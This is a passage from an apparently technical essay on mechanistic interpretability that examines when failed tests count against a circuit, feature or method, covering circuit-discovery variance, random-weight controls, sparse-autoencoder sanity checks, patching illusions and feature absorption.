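Chughtai and colleagues had also found that the network's input weights lay almost entirely in the space spanned by the entries of two matrix representations. When they removed the part of the hidden layer that corresponds to the main matrix product, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

Stander and colleagues could not find the matrices, except for a one-number representation that records whether a rearrangement is even or odd. They found instead that neuron activity depended on cosets, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect. In 228 networks trained on rearrangements of five or six objects, more than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most of these were almost constant within each coset.

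They then tested the coset account with interventions. For example, they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which makes negative totals positive. If all that matters about a total is whether it is zero, this should lower the loss, and the average loss did fall, from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$.

But the interventions might have come out the same in a network that doesn't use cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no nontrivial subgroups for neurons to use.

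| Intervention | Accuracy on $S_5$ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise centred on +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention changed performance in the same direction in both groups, and the absolute value intervention lowered the loss in both. The coset account had passed tests that it could have failed, but networks without any cosets passed them too. Wu and colleagues conclude that such interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for it.

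### A third account, with guarantees

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both earlier teams had missed. The matrices move a small set of vectors onto one another. For three cards, these vectors are the triangle's three corners. Each neuron belongs to an ordered pair of corners $b$ and $b'$, and together the neurons score a candidate $z$ for inputs $x$ and $y$ as

$$f(z\mid x,y)=-\sum_{b,b'} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b-b')\big],$$

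where $a$ is a direction that all the neurons share. If $z$ is right, the matrix in the middle is the identity and every corner stays where it is. A corner overlaps most with itself, but the pair $b=b'$ has weight zero, so this overlap costs nothing. If $z$ is wrong, some corners land on others, and the overlaps now fall on pairs that can have positive weight and lower the score. Suppose the corners have length 1 and their products with $a$ are 1, 0 and −1. Then the right answer scores 2, two wrong answers score 0.5, and the other three score −1.

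This account incorporates the correct parts of the other two. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have the form it describes if and only if they come from a single matrix representation and are constant on cosets. The account also explains why the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained learned one four-dimensional representation of $S_5$ much more often than another of the same dimension. Under the new account, the common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100. The later team could use this result as evidence because the earlier team had published it even though it didn't fit their expectations.

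Wu and colleagues also turned explanations into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network. Such a program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the right answer outscores the others in it, and the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also give the right answer. The share of inputs where this holds is the guaranteed accuracy. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, but takes 2.20 seconds on average, against 0.75 for the program based on the new account.

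Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks trained on $S_5$. The coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. The new account guaranteed nearly 100% for about half of them and 0% for the rest, with 45 networks guaranteed at least 95%. When they inspected the networks, they found 45 that depart from the new account. In some, the neurons don't share one direction $a$, and in others, some pairs of corners are missing.

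The guarantees did not settle the dispute. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but Wu and colleagues warn that a guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against one. Somebody has to translate the informal explanation into a program, and overly cautious choices in that translation can ruin the result. The case against the coset account as a complete explanation rests more on the fact that many choices of weights would fit it, including some that would make a network perform badly. For nearly half of the networks, none of the three accounts is complete.

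### What a failed test counts against

In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself. To derive a prediction, a physicist also has to assume things about the instruments and the conditions. If the prediction fails, either the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is wrong, but logic alone can't show which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to all our beliefs, and philosophers now call it the *Duhem–Quine problem*.

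For a circuit test, let $E$ be the explanation. Let $A$ be the assumption that the ablation removes only what it should, $D$ that the metric measures what the explanation is about, and $P$ that the prompts are within its scope. If together they predict an outcome $O$ and $O$ doesn't happen, then

$$(E\wedge A\wedge D\wedge P)\Rightarrow O,\qquad \neg O\;\Rightarrow\;\neg E\vee\neg A\vee\neg D\vee\neg P .$$

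At least one of the four is false, and it need not be $E$.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, describe a failure of this kind. They studied how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The book on the table" the model should prefer a singular verb, and after "The books on the table" a plural one. Let $Q_M$ be the change in the full model's preference when one prompt replaces the other, and $Q_C$ the same change for the circuit. Their score for a circuit's error is

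$$U=\frac{|Q_C-Q_M|}{|Q_M|}.$$

A search for a separate circuit for each prompt, with a target of 826 connections, gave a low error on most prompts. On prompt 78, however, the error was about 20 times the size of the effect, which looks like a strong counterexample. The error on that prompt was only 0.267 with 31 connections, and it reached about 80 as the search allowed more.

The metric is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the full model's preference shifts by 0.90 on one prompt and the circuit's shifts by 0.85. The gap is 0.05 and $U$ is 0.06. On another prompt, the model's preference shifts by only 0.002 and the circuit's by −0.038. The gap is smaller, at 0.04, but $U$ is 20. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found in their data that the prompts with the largest $U$ tended to be those where the model's preference barely shifted, and that the plain gap $|Q_C-Q_M|$ tended to be smaller on those prompts.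 They conclude that the extreme scores are largely harmless.

That conclusion depends on the claim being tested. Prompt 78 is probably not a counterexample to the claim that the circuit shifts the preference by about the right amount. But even a small gap can reverse the choice of verb, which matters if the claim is that the circuit produces the same verb as the model. Zhang and colleagues' matched comparison in the previous section is a reason not to dismiss all such reversals as close calls.

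Researchers can narrow down the source of a disagreement by changing one assumption at a time, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did when they changed only how they paired their prompts. The failures that remained after that change are stronger evidence against the circuit than those that disappeared.

### 7,561 analyses of one behaviour

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders brought this problem to the field's attention in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). They found that seemingly minor changes to an ablation could greatly change a circuit's faithfulness, and concluded that the score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit. (Chughtai had also led the work on the matrix account.)

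*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) used the software from that work to vary many choices at once. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic, so Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same model would file compatible descriptions.

Mahale searched GPT-2 small for circuits that perform indirect object identification, the task of choosing "Mary" over "John". The plan combined seven search objectives, seven ablations, four ways of corrupting prompts, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt formats and five random samples of prompts. Not every corruption applies to every ablation, so there were 18,480 combinations. One search objective crashed every time, leaving 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned it into a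 short statement about the circuit's size and whether it lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The maximum possible with nine distinct statements is about 89%. The most common statement, at 41.1%, was that a large, widely distributed circuit is in the early layers. The next, at 28.5%, was that a sparse circuit is in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

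Mahale then held some of the choices fixed, and compared the results with random circuits of the same sizes.

| Held fixed | Circuits found by search: pairs that disagree | Random circuits: pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% | – |
| Ablation | 70.1% | – |
| Metric | 59.4% | – |
| Circuit size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Circuit size, comparing only the layers | 27.1% | 38.2% |

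Among circuits of equal size, those found by search agree with each other more often than random ones do. The search appears to do worse than chance in the top row because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every attention head and MLP in the model, so all large random circuits get the same statement. The circuits found by search carry information about the model, though Mahale argues that they are still too inconsistent to file as evidence.

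Fixing the circuit's size lowers disagreement far more than fixing any of the planned choices. Most of the 73.2% therefore comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. About 60% of the 7,561 circuits have a target size of either 10 or 10,000 connections, out of 32,491 in the model. Accuracy ranges from 51% to 95% across the sizes. If a correct answer means ranking the right name above the wrong one, 51% is about chance, and a circuit that performs at that level is a weak rival to one that can do the task.

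The metrics also measure different things. "Comprehensiveness" usually measures how much performance on a task drops when researchers remove the circuit, and "sufficiency" measures how well the circuit performs by itself. The threshold excluded 13 of the 3,960 combinations that used comprehensiveness and 3,083 of the 3,960 that used sufficiency. As a result, just over half of all the surviving circuits were found using comprehensiveness. Two analysts who used different metrics here may both be right about what they measured.

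Small circuit size can't explain all the disagreement, however. Even at 2,000 connections, 57% of pairs disagree, and all the statements match only at 5,000 and above. Mahale's results are also limited to one model and one task. A replication is planned on Pythia-160m, a model from another family, with success criteria fixed in advance.

### Can different circuits do the same computation?

If a model has several routes to the same answer, repeated searches may find different ones. Two circuits could then share few connections and still describe the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues found evidence for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), two months before Mahale's study.

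Makou and colleagues used copying as their main task. The prompt contains five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the same five words again, and the model should repeat the target. They built four versions of the task that differ only in how common the words are, plus a mixed version. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models using ACDC, a search method that deletes connections one at a time.

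The circuits looked specialised, but connections that appeared to be specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the circuits for two different versions shared on average 37% of their combined connections. Most earlier comparisons would have ended with that figure, but Makou and colleagues also tested what the differing connections do. They took the core of connections shared by all five versions, added the connections found for only one version, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the same model, the gain was 75.6 percentage points on that version and 73.3 on the others.

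In the largest model, two circuits extracted for the *same* version shared only about 39% of their connections, so most of the variation has nothing to do with how common the words are. Makou and colleagues also copied internal states between runs on different versions. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same version made almost no difference.

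To check whether these tests could have missed a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or looking up a memorised answer, with one token indicating which rule to use. In six of them, ablations confirmed that the rules depend on different components. The same procedure then produced circuits that shared 21% of their connections, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small networks where the mechanisms are sharply divided.

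Mahale anticipated the objection that all those conflicting circuits might be interchangeable in this way, and rejected it. Circuits in that study agreed on whether a prompt was right or wrong 60% of the time, but most of this agreement was due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Mahale's value was 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

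Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78 to 93% for their four larger models, but they don't correct it for chance. Their circuits' average accuracy on these models was between 88% and 96%. Two circuits with 88% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on about 79% of prompts ($0.88^2+0.12^2$), and two with 96% accuracy would agree on about 92%. These values almost exactly match the reported range. So this measure doesn't show that the circuits fail on the same prompts, and the kappa in their study might also be low, in which case the two results wouldn't conflict. Their case for interchangeable circuits has to rest on the other tests, which are stronger.

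The two studies also varied different things. Makou and colleagues mostly changed the data and kept the search method, ablation and metric fixed. Mahale found that changing the sample of prompts hardly affected the statements, so the studies are compatible on that point. Makou and colleagues repeated the comparison with another search method, EAP-IG, and its circuits also did about as well on the other versions as on their own, with an advantage of at most 4.6 percentage points. But the two methods' circuits were not equally faithful to the model. In the largest model, EAP-IG circuits answered 2% of prompts correctly, compared with 88% for ACDC circuits of the same size. They needed five times as many connections to reach 60%.

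The papers still disagree on the general lesson. Makou and colleagues suggest that search methods draw from a set of circuits that all do the same thing, whereas Mahale concludes that they don't. A fair test would use only those of Mahale's circuits that perform the task well. It would take the core that two of them share, add each circuit's other connections to it separately, and check whether both additions improve performance. The test should also report kappa, because the circuits in the previous section matched the model's right answers but missed most of its errors.

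Other work suggests that when two analyses disagree, sometimes neither may be wrong. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained tiny networks on logical functions and listed every possible explanation. They found many circuits with zero error, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network under interventions. These numbers grew quickly with network size. Two analysts could therefore reach different explanations that both pass every test they have agreed on. Neither explanation would be a counterexample to the other, but the existence of both would refute the claim that either is the only explanation.

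### When the wording changes the circuit

Disagreements between circuits for different phrasings of a task are harder to dismiss. Wu, Tonin and Cevher extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits formed two groups that matched two sets of sentence templates. Circuits overlapped heavily within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. Wu, Tonin and Cevher also found that circuits depend on the template for indirect objects and for the "greater-than" task, and in Pythia-160m.

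Given the copying experiments, low overlap alone can't establish that a model uses different mechanisms. Wu, Tonin and Cevher describe one case with a functional difference. On one prompt, they found a circuit that should push the model towards plural verbs, but when they patched it on another prompt, it pushed the model towards singular verbs. This single case is direct evidence against the assumption that a circuit found on some phrasings will control the behaviour on all phrasings.

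Unstable circuits also have partial remedies. Wu, Tonin and Cevher propose scoring connections by tracking how each activation changes as the input moves gradually from one prompt to the other. When they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same pool, the resulting circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. *Certified Circuits* runs a search method on many random subsets of the data and keeps only the components whose selection provably doesn't change under a limited number of edits to the dataset.

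Both remedies address changes in the data. In Mahale's study, changing the metric accounted for the most disagreement between statements, while changing the sample of prompts accounted for almost none. Two certified circuits could still conflict if their analysts chose different metrics or ablations.

### Counterexample or difference of settings?

A practical rule is to rerun the failing case with the settings given in the original explanation. If the case is within the explanation's scope and the prediction still fails, it is a counterexample. If the failure disappears, the disagreement comes from the settings, and changing them one at a time can show which one matters. An explanation given without settings implicitly covers any reasonable choice, so a conflicting result under another reasonable choice refutes that broader claim.

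| Disagreement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Matrices or cosets in $S_5$ networks | Not a counterexample for single neurons, because both descriptions hold. Neither is a complete mechanism. |
| The 45 networks that depart from the third account | Counterexamples to the claim that networks trained on $S_5$ generally work this way. |
| Prompt 78, with an error of 20 | Probably a difference of settings, unless the claim is about which verb the circuit chooses. |
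| "Early layers" or "late layers" for indirect objects | A difference of settings if each statement names its metric, ablation and circuit size. A counterexample to any claim about location that names none of them. |
| Different copying circuits for rare and common words | A counterexample to the inference that different circuits mean different mechanisms. |
| A circuit that reverses its effect on another prompt | A counterexample to the claim that it controls the task in general. |

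The fourth row will probably be the most common case, and the verdict depends on what the analysts wrote down. Wang and colleagues specified their ablation, their metric and their 26 heads, so Mahale's ten-connection circuit, found in other layers with a different metric, doesn't refute them. Mahale's results do count against someone who cites their paper for the claim, without any of those conditions, that GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects in its late layers.

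## Which failures count against a whole method?

When a circuit fails on prompts about kisses and necklaces, the failure counts against that circuit. If the method behind an explanation is at fault, the failure also counts against every other explanation that researchers accepted on the same kind of evidence. The easiest way to catch a faulty method is to apply it to a network with nothing to find.

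### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis linked activity in the salmon's brain to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis involved many statistical tests with no correction for their number, so some came out positive by chance. Méloux and colleagues named their paper after this study.

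In AI research, the equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights. It has the architecture of a trained network but has learned nothing, which makes it a *null model*, a control known to lack the mechanism researchers are looking for.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this check well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. They replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, working backwards from the output layer, and checked whether the maps changed. Maps from plain gradients did, but some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before. These methods behave much like edge detectors, and an image's edges don't depend on the classifier's weights. Maps that fail the test can't be used to explain what a classifier has learned.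 Passing is weaker evidence, because a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

Probes have a similar problem. Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights, and a simple probe on its activations still distinguished positive sentences from negative ones better than chance. A random network scrambles its input but can preserve the information in it, and a word like "awful" is evidence that a sentence is negative even without further computation.

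They therefore propose comparing a trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the probe's accuracy on the trained network and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ its accuracy on $B$ copies with fresh random weights. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If 12 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is 13/101, or about 0.13, which is weak evidence that training explains the result. The test doesn't need many random networks, since with 20 the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

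Méloux and colleagues ran this test on three properties, with 100 random networks for each.

| Property | Model | Better than guessing? | Better than random networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | In every layer | In no layer |
| Parts of speech | BERT | In every layer | Only in the middle layers |
| Location of a named place | Pythia-160m | Yes | In the final layers |

The test undermines the inference that a network computes a property because a probe for that property beats guessing. Much of the information about parts of speech, for instance, comes with the words themselves. BERT may still compute something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, though never enough to be significant.

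The test can also give a positive result. For place names, the random networks kept Pythia's trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than that.

### Do sparse autoencoders fail the same check?

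Sparse autoencoders often produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so researchers usually have a language model write each label from examples of text that activate the feature. A language model then uses the label to predict where else the feature activates. The *automated interpretability score* measures how well these predictions match the feature's actual activations.

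Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings the features from both had similar interpretability scores, especially for larger models. As a further control, they gave a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding. Its features then scored close to chance, which suggests that the scoring wasn't simply lenient.

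This result started an argument about what had failed. In a forum thread whose title begins *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter blames the evaluation and would bet that features from random networks are much worse in quality. Another points out that random networks still yield features that activate on a single token. These are the easiest to label, because a language model can apply the rule "activates on this token" almost perfectly.

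The examples that Heap and colleagues published support this view. They cover nine features from random networks, and each feature activates on only one word or word fragment in its top examples. One responds to "small" and another to "papers". A third responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its automatic label describes nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

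Heap and colleagues measured the difference with entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\ln p_t .$$

A feature that activates only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which is expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In random models, entropy was generally lower, and the features didn't become more complex with depth. The autoencoders therefore captured a difference between trained and random models that the usual score did not show.

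The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current title refers to the metrics instead, and Heap and colleagues stress that they don't claim autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. A catalogue entry based on the original title would probably have counted the failure against autoencoders rather than the metrics.

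Other checks do separate trained networks from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high scores for features from a random GPT-2, but those features did not reappear when the autoencoder was retrained from a different random start. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applies the random-weight control to a method that looks for features in a model's raw activation dimensions, without an autoencoder. The method looked for 175 features and found none in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in a random Mistral 7B. Lan and colleagues list the lack of such checks among the field's common pitfalls, and these results show that a method can largely pass such checks.

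### Random parts inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder. Each feature has a direction, which the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. If the standard scores depend on learning the right directions, an autoencoder with random directions should score badly.

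They tried two versions on Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. One fixed the directions at random values. The other let training adjust them but kept each one close to its random starting point, with a cosine of at least 0.8 between the two. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

The autoencoders that stayed near their starting points nearly matched fully trained ones. Their average interpretability score was 0.88, against 0.90, and they explained 79% of the variance in the activations, against 85%. They did as well or better on a test of whether changing features could edit one fact about a city without altering others.

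These autoencoders are less random than they sound. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still reach 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that start, so training can still change it substantially. Fully fixed directions are a fairer null model. They explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test, where full training gave 0.72 to 0.74. But in a test that picks the single best feature for recognising a concept, such as the topic of a news story, they matched the fully trained version at 70% accuracy. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

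Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known directions, each active equally often, to see whether autoencoders could recover them. Three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them recovered only 3 directions. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were active much more often than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

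These results show that good reconstruction does not prove an autoencoder has found the right features. TopK's success on the easier data shows that sparse autoencoders can work. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of current evaluation and not a verdict on autoencoders.

### A map that can fit any algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is a more demanding way to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers choose a variable in the algorithm, such as the order in which two names appear. An *alignment map* converts the network's activations into new coordinates, some of which should hold that variable. The researchers replace those coordinates with their values from a run on another input, convert everything back into activations, and let the network finish. The score is the share of trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after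 the same swap.

Most studies allow only linear alignment maps, such as rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that the test is meaningless without such a limit because, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly matched to any network that solves the task.

The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. A map can then recover the input from its activations and write the value that the algorithm would compute into the chosen coordinates. After a swap, the coordinates may form a combination that no real input produces. The map can translate this combination into any unused activations that lead to the required output, and a third assumption guarantees that every layer has activations leading to each output. The proof also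 assumes that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

In experiments, the network didn't even need to solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters against an algorithm for indirect object identification whose only internal variable was the order of the names. With a flexible map, random networks of every size scored 100%. With linear maps, the 410-million-parameter model scored close to 100% only after full training, as it should in a useful test.

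The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting. In their experiments, one simple algorithm, which copies the first part of the input and does the rest in a single step, stayed near 50% even with a flexible map. They suspect the map was too small.

The result shows that a high score from an unrestricted map isn't evidence that a network uses an algorithm. Linear maps can still provide evidence, but only under the assumption that the network stores the variable linearly. Without that assumption, researchers have no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

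### A patch that works through an unused route

Linear methods can also mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described an illusion that can arise when researchers patch a single direction in a network's activations instead of a whole component.

A tiny network is enough to show it. The input $x$ is 1 or −1, and the output should equal the input. The value reaches the output by a route $r=x$ that the researchers leave alone. In the part of the network that they patch, there are two directions. The first is $u=x$, which carries the input but has no effect on the output. The second, $d$, does affect the output but is 0 on every normal input. The output is

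$$y=r+2d.$$

The researchers patch from a run with $x=-1$ into a run with $x=1$. If they have found where the network stores $x$, the output should change from 1 to −1.

| What they patch | $(u,d)$ afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| $u$ | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| $d$ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The diagonal between $u$ and $d$ | (0, −1) | −1 |

The diagonal direction is $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The original run has a component of $1/\sqrt2$ along it, and the other run has $-1/\sqrt2$. Replacing the first component with the second adds $-\sqrt2\,v=(-1,-1)$ to the activations. This sets $d$ to −1, a value it never takes on normal inputs, and changes the output exactly as predicted.

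The network never uses the diagonal, even though $x$ seems to be stored there. The patch takes information from a direction that has no effect on the output and moves it into one that is normally inactive. For a direction at angle $\theta$ to $u$, patching from input $x'$ into input $x$ changes the output by $(x'-x)\sin 2\theta$. The effect is largest at 45 degrees, so an automatic search for the most effective direction would choose the diagonal.

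Makelov, Lange and Nanda reported the same illusion in real language models, on indirect object identification and factual recall. One way to detect it is to remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patch only the rest. In the tiny network, this leaves $d$, and patching $d$ alone does nothing. They concluded that a successful patch needs more support, not that researchers should stop patching directions.

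Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues published a reply in 2024. Some of them had developed a leading method for finding such directions. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it, so a test based on it could reject good explanations. They credited Makelov, Lange and Nanda's paper with moving the field forward, but attributed the illusions in real models to how the three had trained and evaluated their directions.

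The arithmetic of the tiny network still holds after the reply. That one case shows that patching a direction can change the output as predicted even when the network does not normally use that direction. The two teams disagree about how often this happens in practice and how to recognise it. Even a misleading patch is evidence about how to change a model's output, which may be enough for someone who wants to edit its behaviour.

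### Features that miss what their labels describe

The "starts with S" feature that fails to activate on "short" is an example of *feature absorption*. David Chanin and colleagues studied it in *A Is for Absorption* (2025). They chose first letters because anyone can check which letter a token starts with, so researchers know where the feature should activate.

The cause is the training objective. A standard sparse autoencoder minimises its reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda$ times the sum of its feature activations, which keeps the number of active features small. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" as a direction $s$ and the word "short" as a direction $t$, both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short", its activations are $s+t$. An autoencoder can reconstruct this in two ways:

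| | Direction of the "short" feature | Activation of "starts with S" | Activation of "short" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | $t$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | $(s+t)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but absorption lowers the penalty by $0.59\lambda$ every time "short" appears. On other words that start with S, the penalty is the same for both solutions. Training therefore favours the solution in which "starts with S" has an exception for "short". Absorption lowers the penalty in the same way whenever one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S".

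Chanin and colleagues found absorption in hundreds of autoencoders trained on language models, and adjusting the autoencoders' size or sparsity did not remove it. A feature's failure to activate therefore does not show that the concept is absent. Lan and colleagues recommend checking how many instances of a concept a feature activates on, not just whether its activations fit the label.

In the example, $s$ is still part of the network's activations, and a probe trained on them could find it. Researchers have also reduced absorption by changing the autoencoders. *Matryoshka* autoencoders contain a series of nested dictionaries, and the smallest has to reconstruct the activations without the narrower features in the larger ones. Matryoshka was one of the three designs that recovered few directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, but the directions in that data were active independently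 of one another, so the experiment doesn't test whether the design reduces absorption.

### Coffee and coffins

A feature can also activate on text that doesn't match its label. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to replicate Anthropic's 2024 work on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet. They had no access to Claude's internals, so they used Llama 3.1 8B and public autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer.

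The basic results held up. A feature in layer 18 with the label "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. The feature was also tested with *steering*, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation to influence the output. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but raising the coffee feature changed the drink to coffee. Features for regret, for lists and for phrases like "would have" also behaved as their labels suggested.

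Another feature, in layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee" but activated on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people at a funeral, ending in "lowered the". Normally, the model went on to write about a coffin. With the feature suppressed, it used other words, such as "casket", instead of "coffin". A "Morocco" feature similarly activated on other words containing "mor". A feature for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also activated on a photographer's exposure settings.

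"Coffin" is a clear counterexample to the label "references to coffee". It's much weaker evidence against the feature, which can be described simply as responding to "coff". The steering result fits that description, because suppressing the feature removed the word "coffin" but not the idea. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that failures like these could come from the feature, the automatic label or the steering. They also point out that Anthropic's researchers had described automatic labels as hypotheses.

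Automated scoring could easily miss a mistake like this. In the procedure that Korznikov and colleagues used, a language model writes each label from up to 15 examples. A language model then applies the label to 50 sentences that activate the feature and 50 that don't. Suppose that one in 50 of the "coff" feature's activations is on "coffin". Even if the 15 examples were a random sample, they would include no coffins 74% of the time. The label "references to coffee" would then get about one of the 100 test sentences wrong, for a score of 99%. (In practice, the examples are the ones that activate the feature most strongly, which could make rarer uses even less likely to appear.)

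Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and did not estimate how common such features are. They argue that for safety-critical uses, even a few easily found failures should cause concern. This is a fair objection to relying on unchecked labels, but it doesn't show that most labels are wrong. Applying the findings to Claude also requires assuming that different models learn similar features.

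### A concept without a direction

Linear probes, linear alignment maps and sparse autoencoders all look for directions in a network's activations. The strong linear representation hypothesis, that every concept has such a direction, would justify this approach. Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported a counterexample to the hypothesis in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024).

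In one experiment, recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward, were trained to repeat the sequence afterwards. The smallest networks stored the tokens at different scales, so that each position contributed much more to the memory than the next, instead of giving each position its own direction.

A memory with a single number shows why this is a problem for linear methods. Let two tokens $a$ and $b$ each be 1 or −1, and let the network store

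$$h=a+0.1\,b.$$

| $h$ | −1.1 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The sign of $h$ gives $a$. Subtracting $a$ then leaves $0.1\,b$, whose sign gives $b$. But a linear probe on a single number can only pick a cut-off, and no cut-off separates the two values of $b$, so the probe would miss information that the network stores and uses.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether the networks worked this way by learning the scale for each position and using it to change individual tokens in memory. These interventions succeeded in the smallest networks, but larger networks had linear representations.

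Small recurrent networks that repeat sequences differ greatly from current language models, but they are enough to refute the strong hypothesis. Linear representations may still be the norm in large transformers. The finding is also compatible with the claim that networks store information at different scales when they have too little room for separate directions, which is more informative than saying that some concepts are linear. Researchers could test this by training other kinds of network with less and less memory and checking whether their linear representations disappear.

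## How do mathematicians and software engineers keep records of failures?

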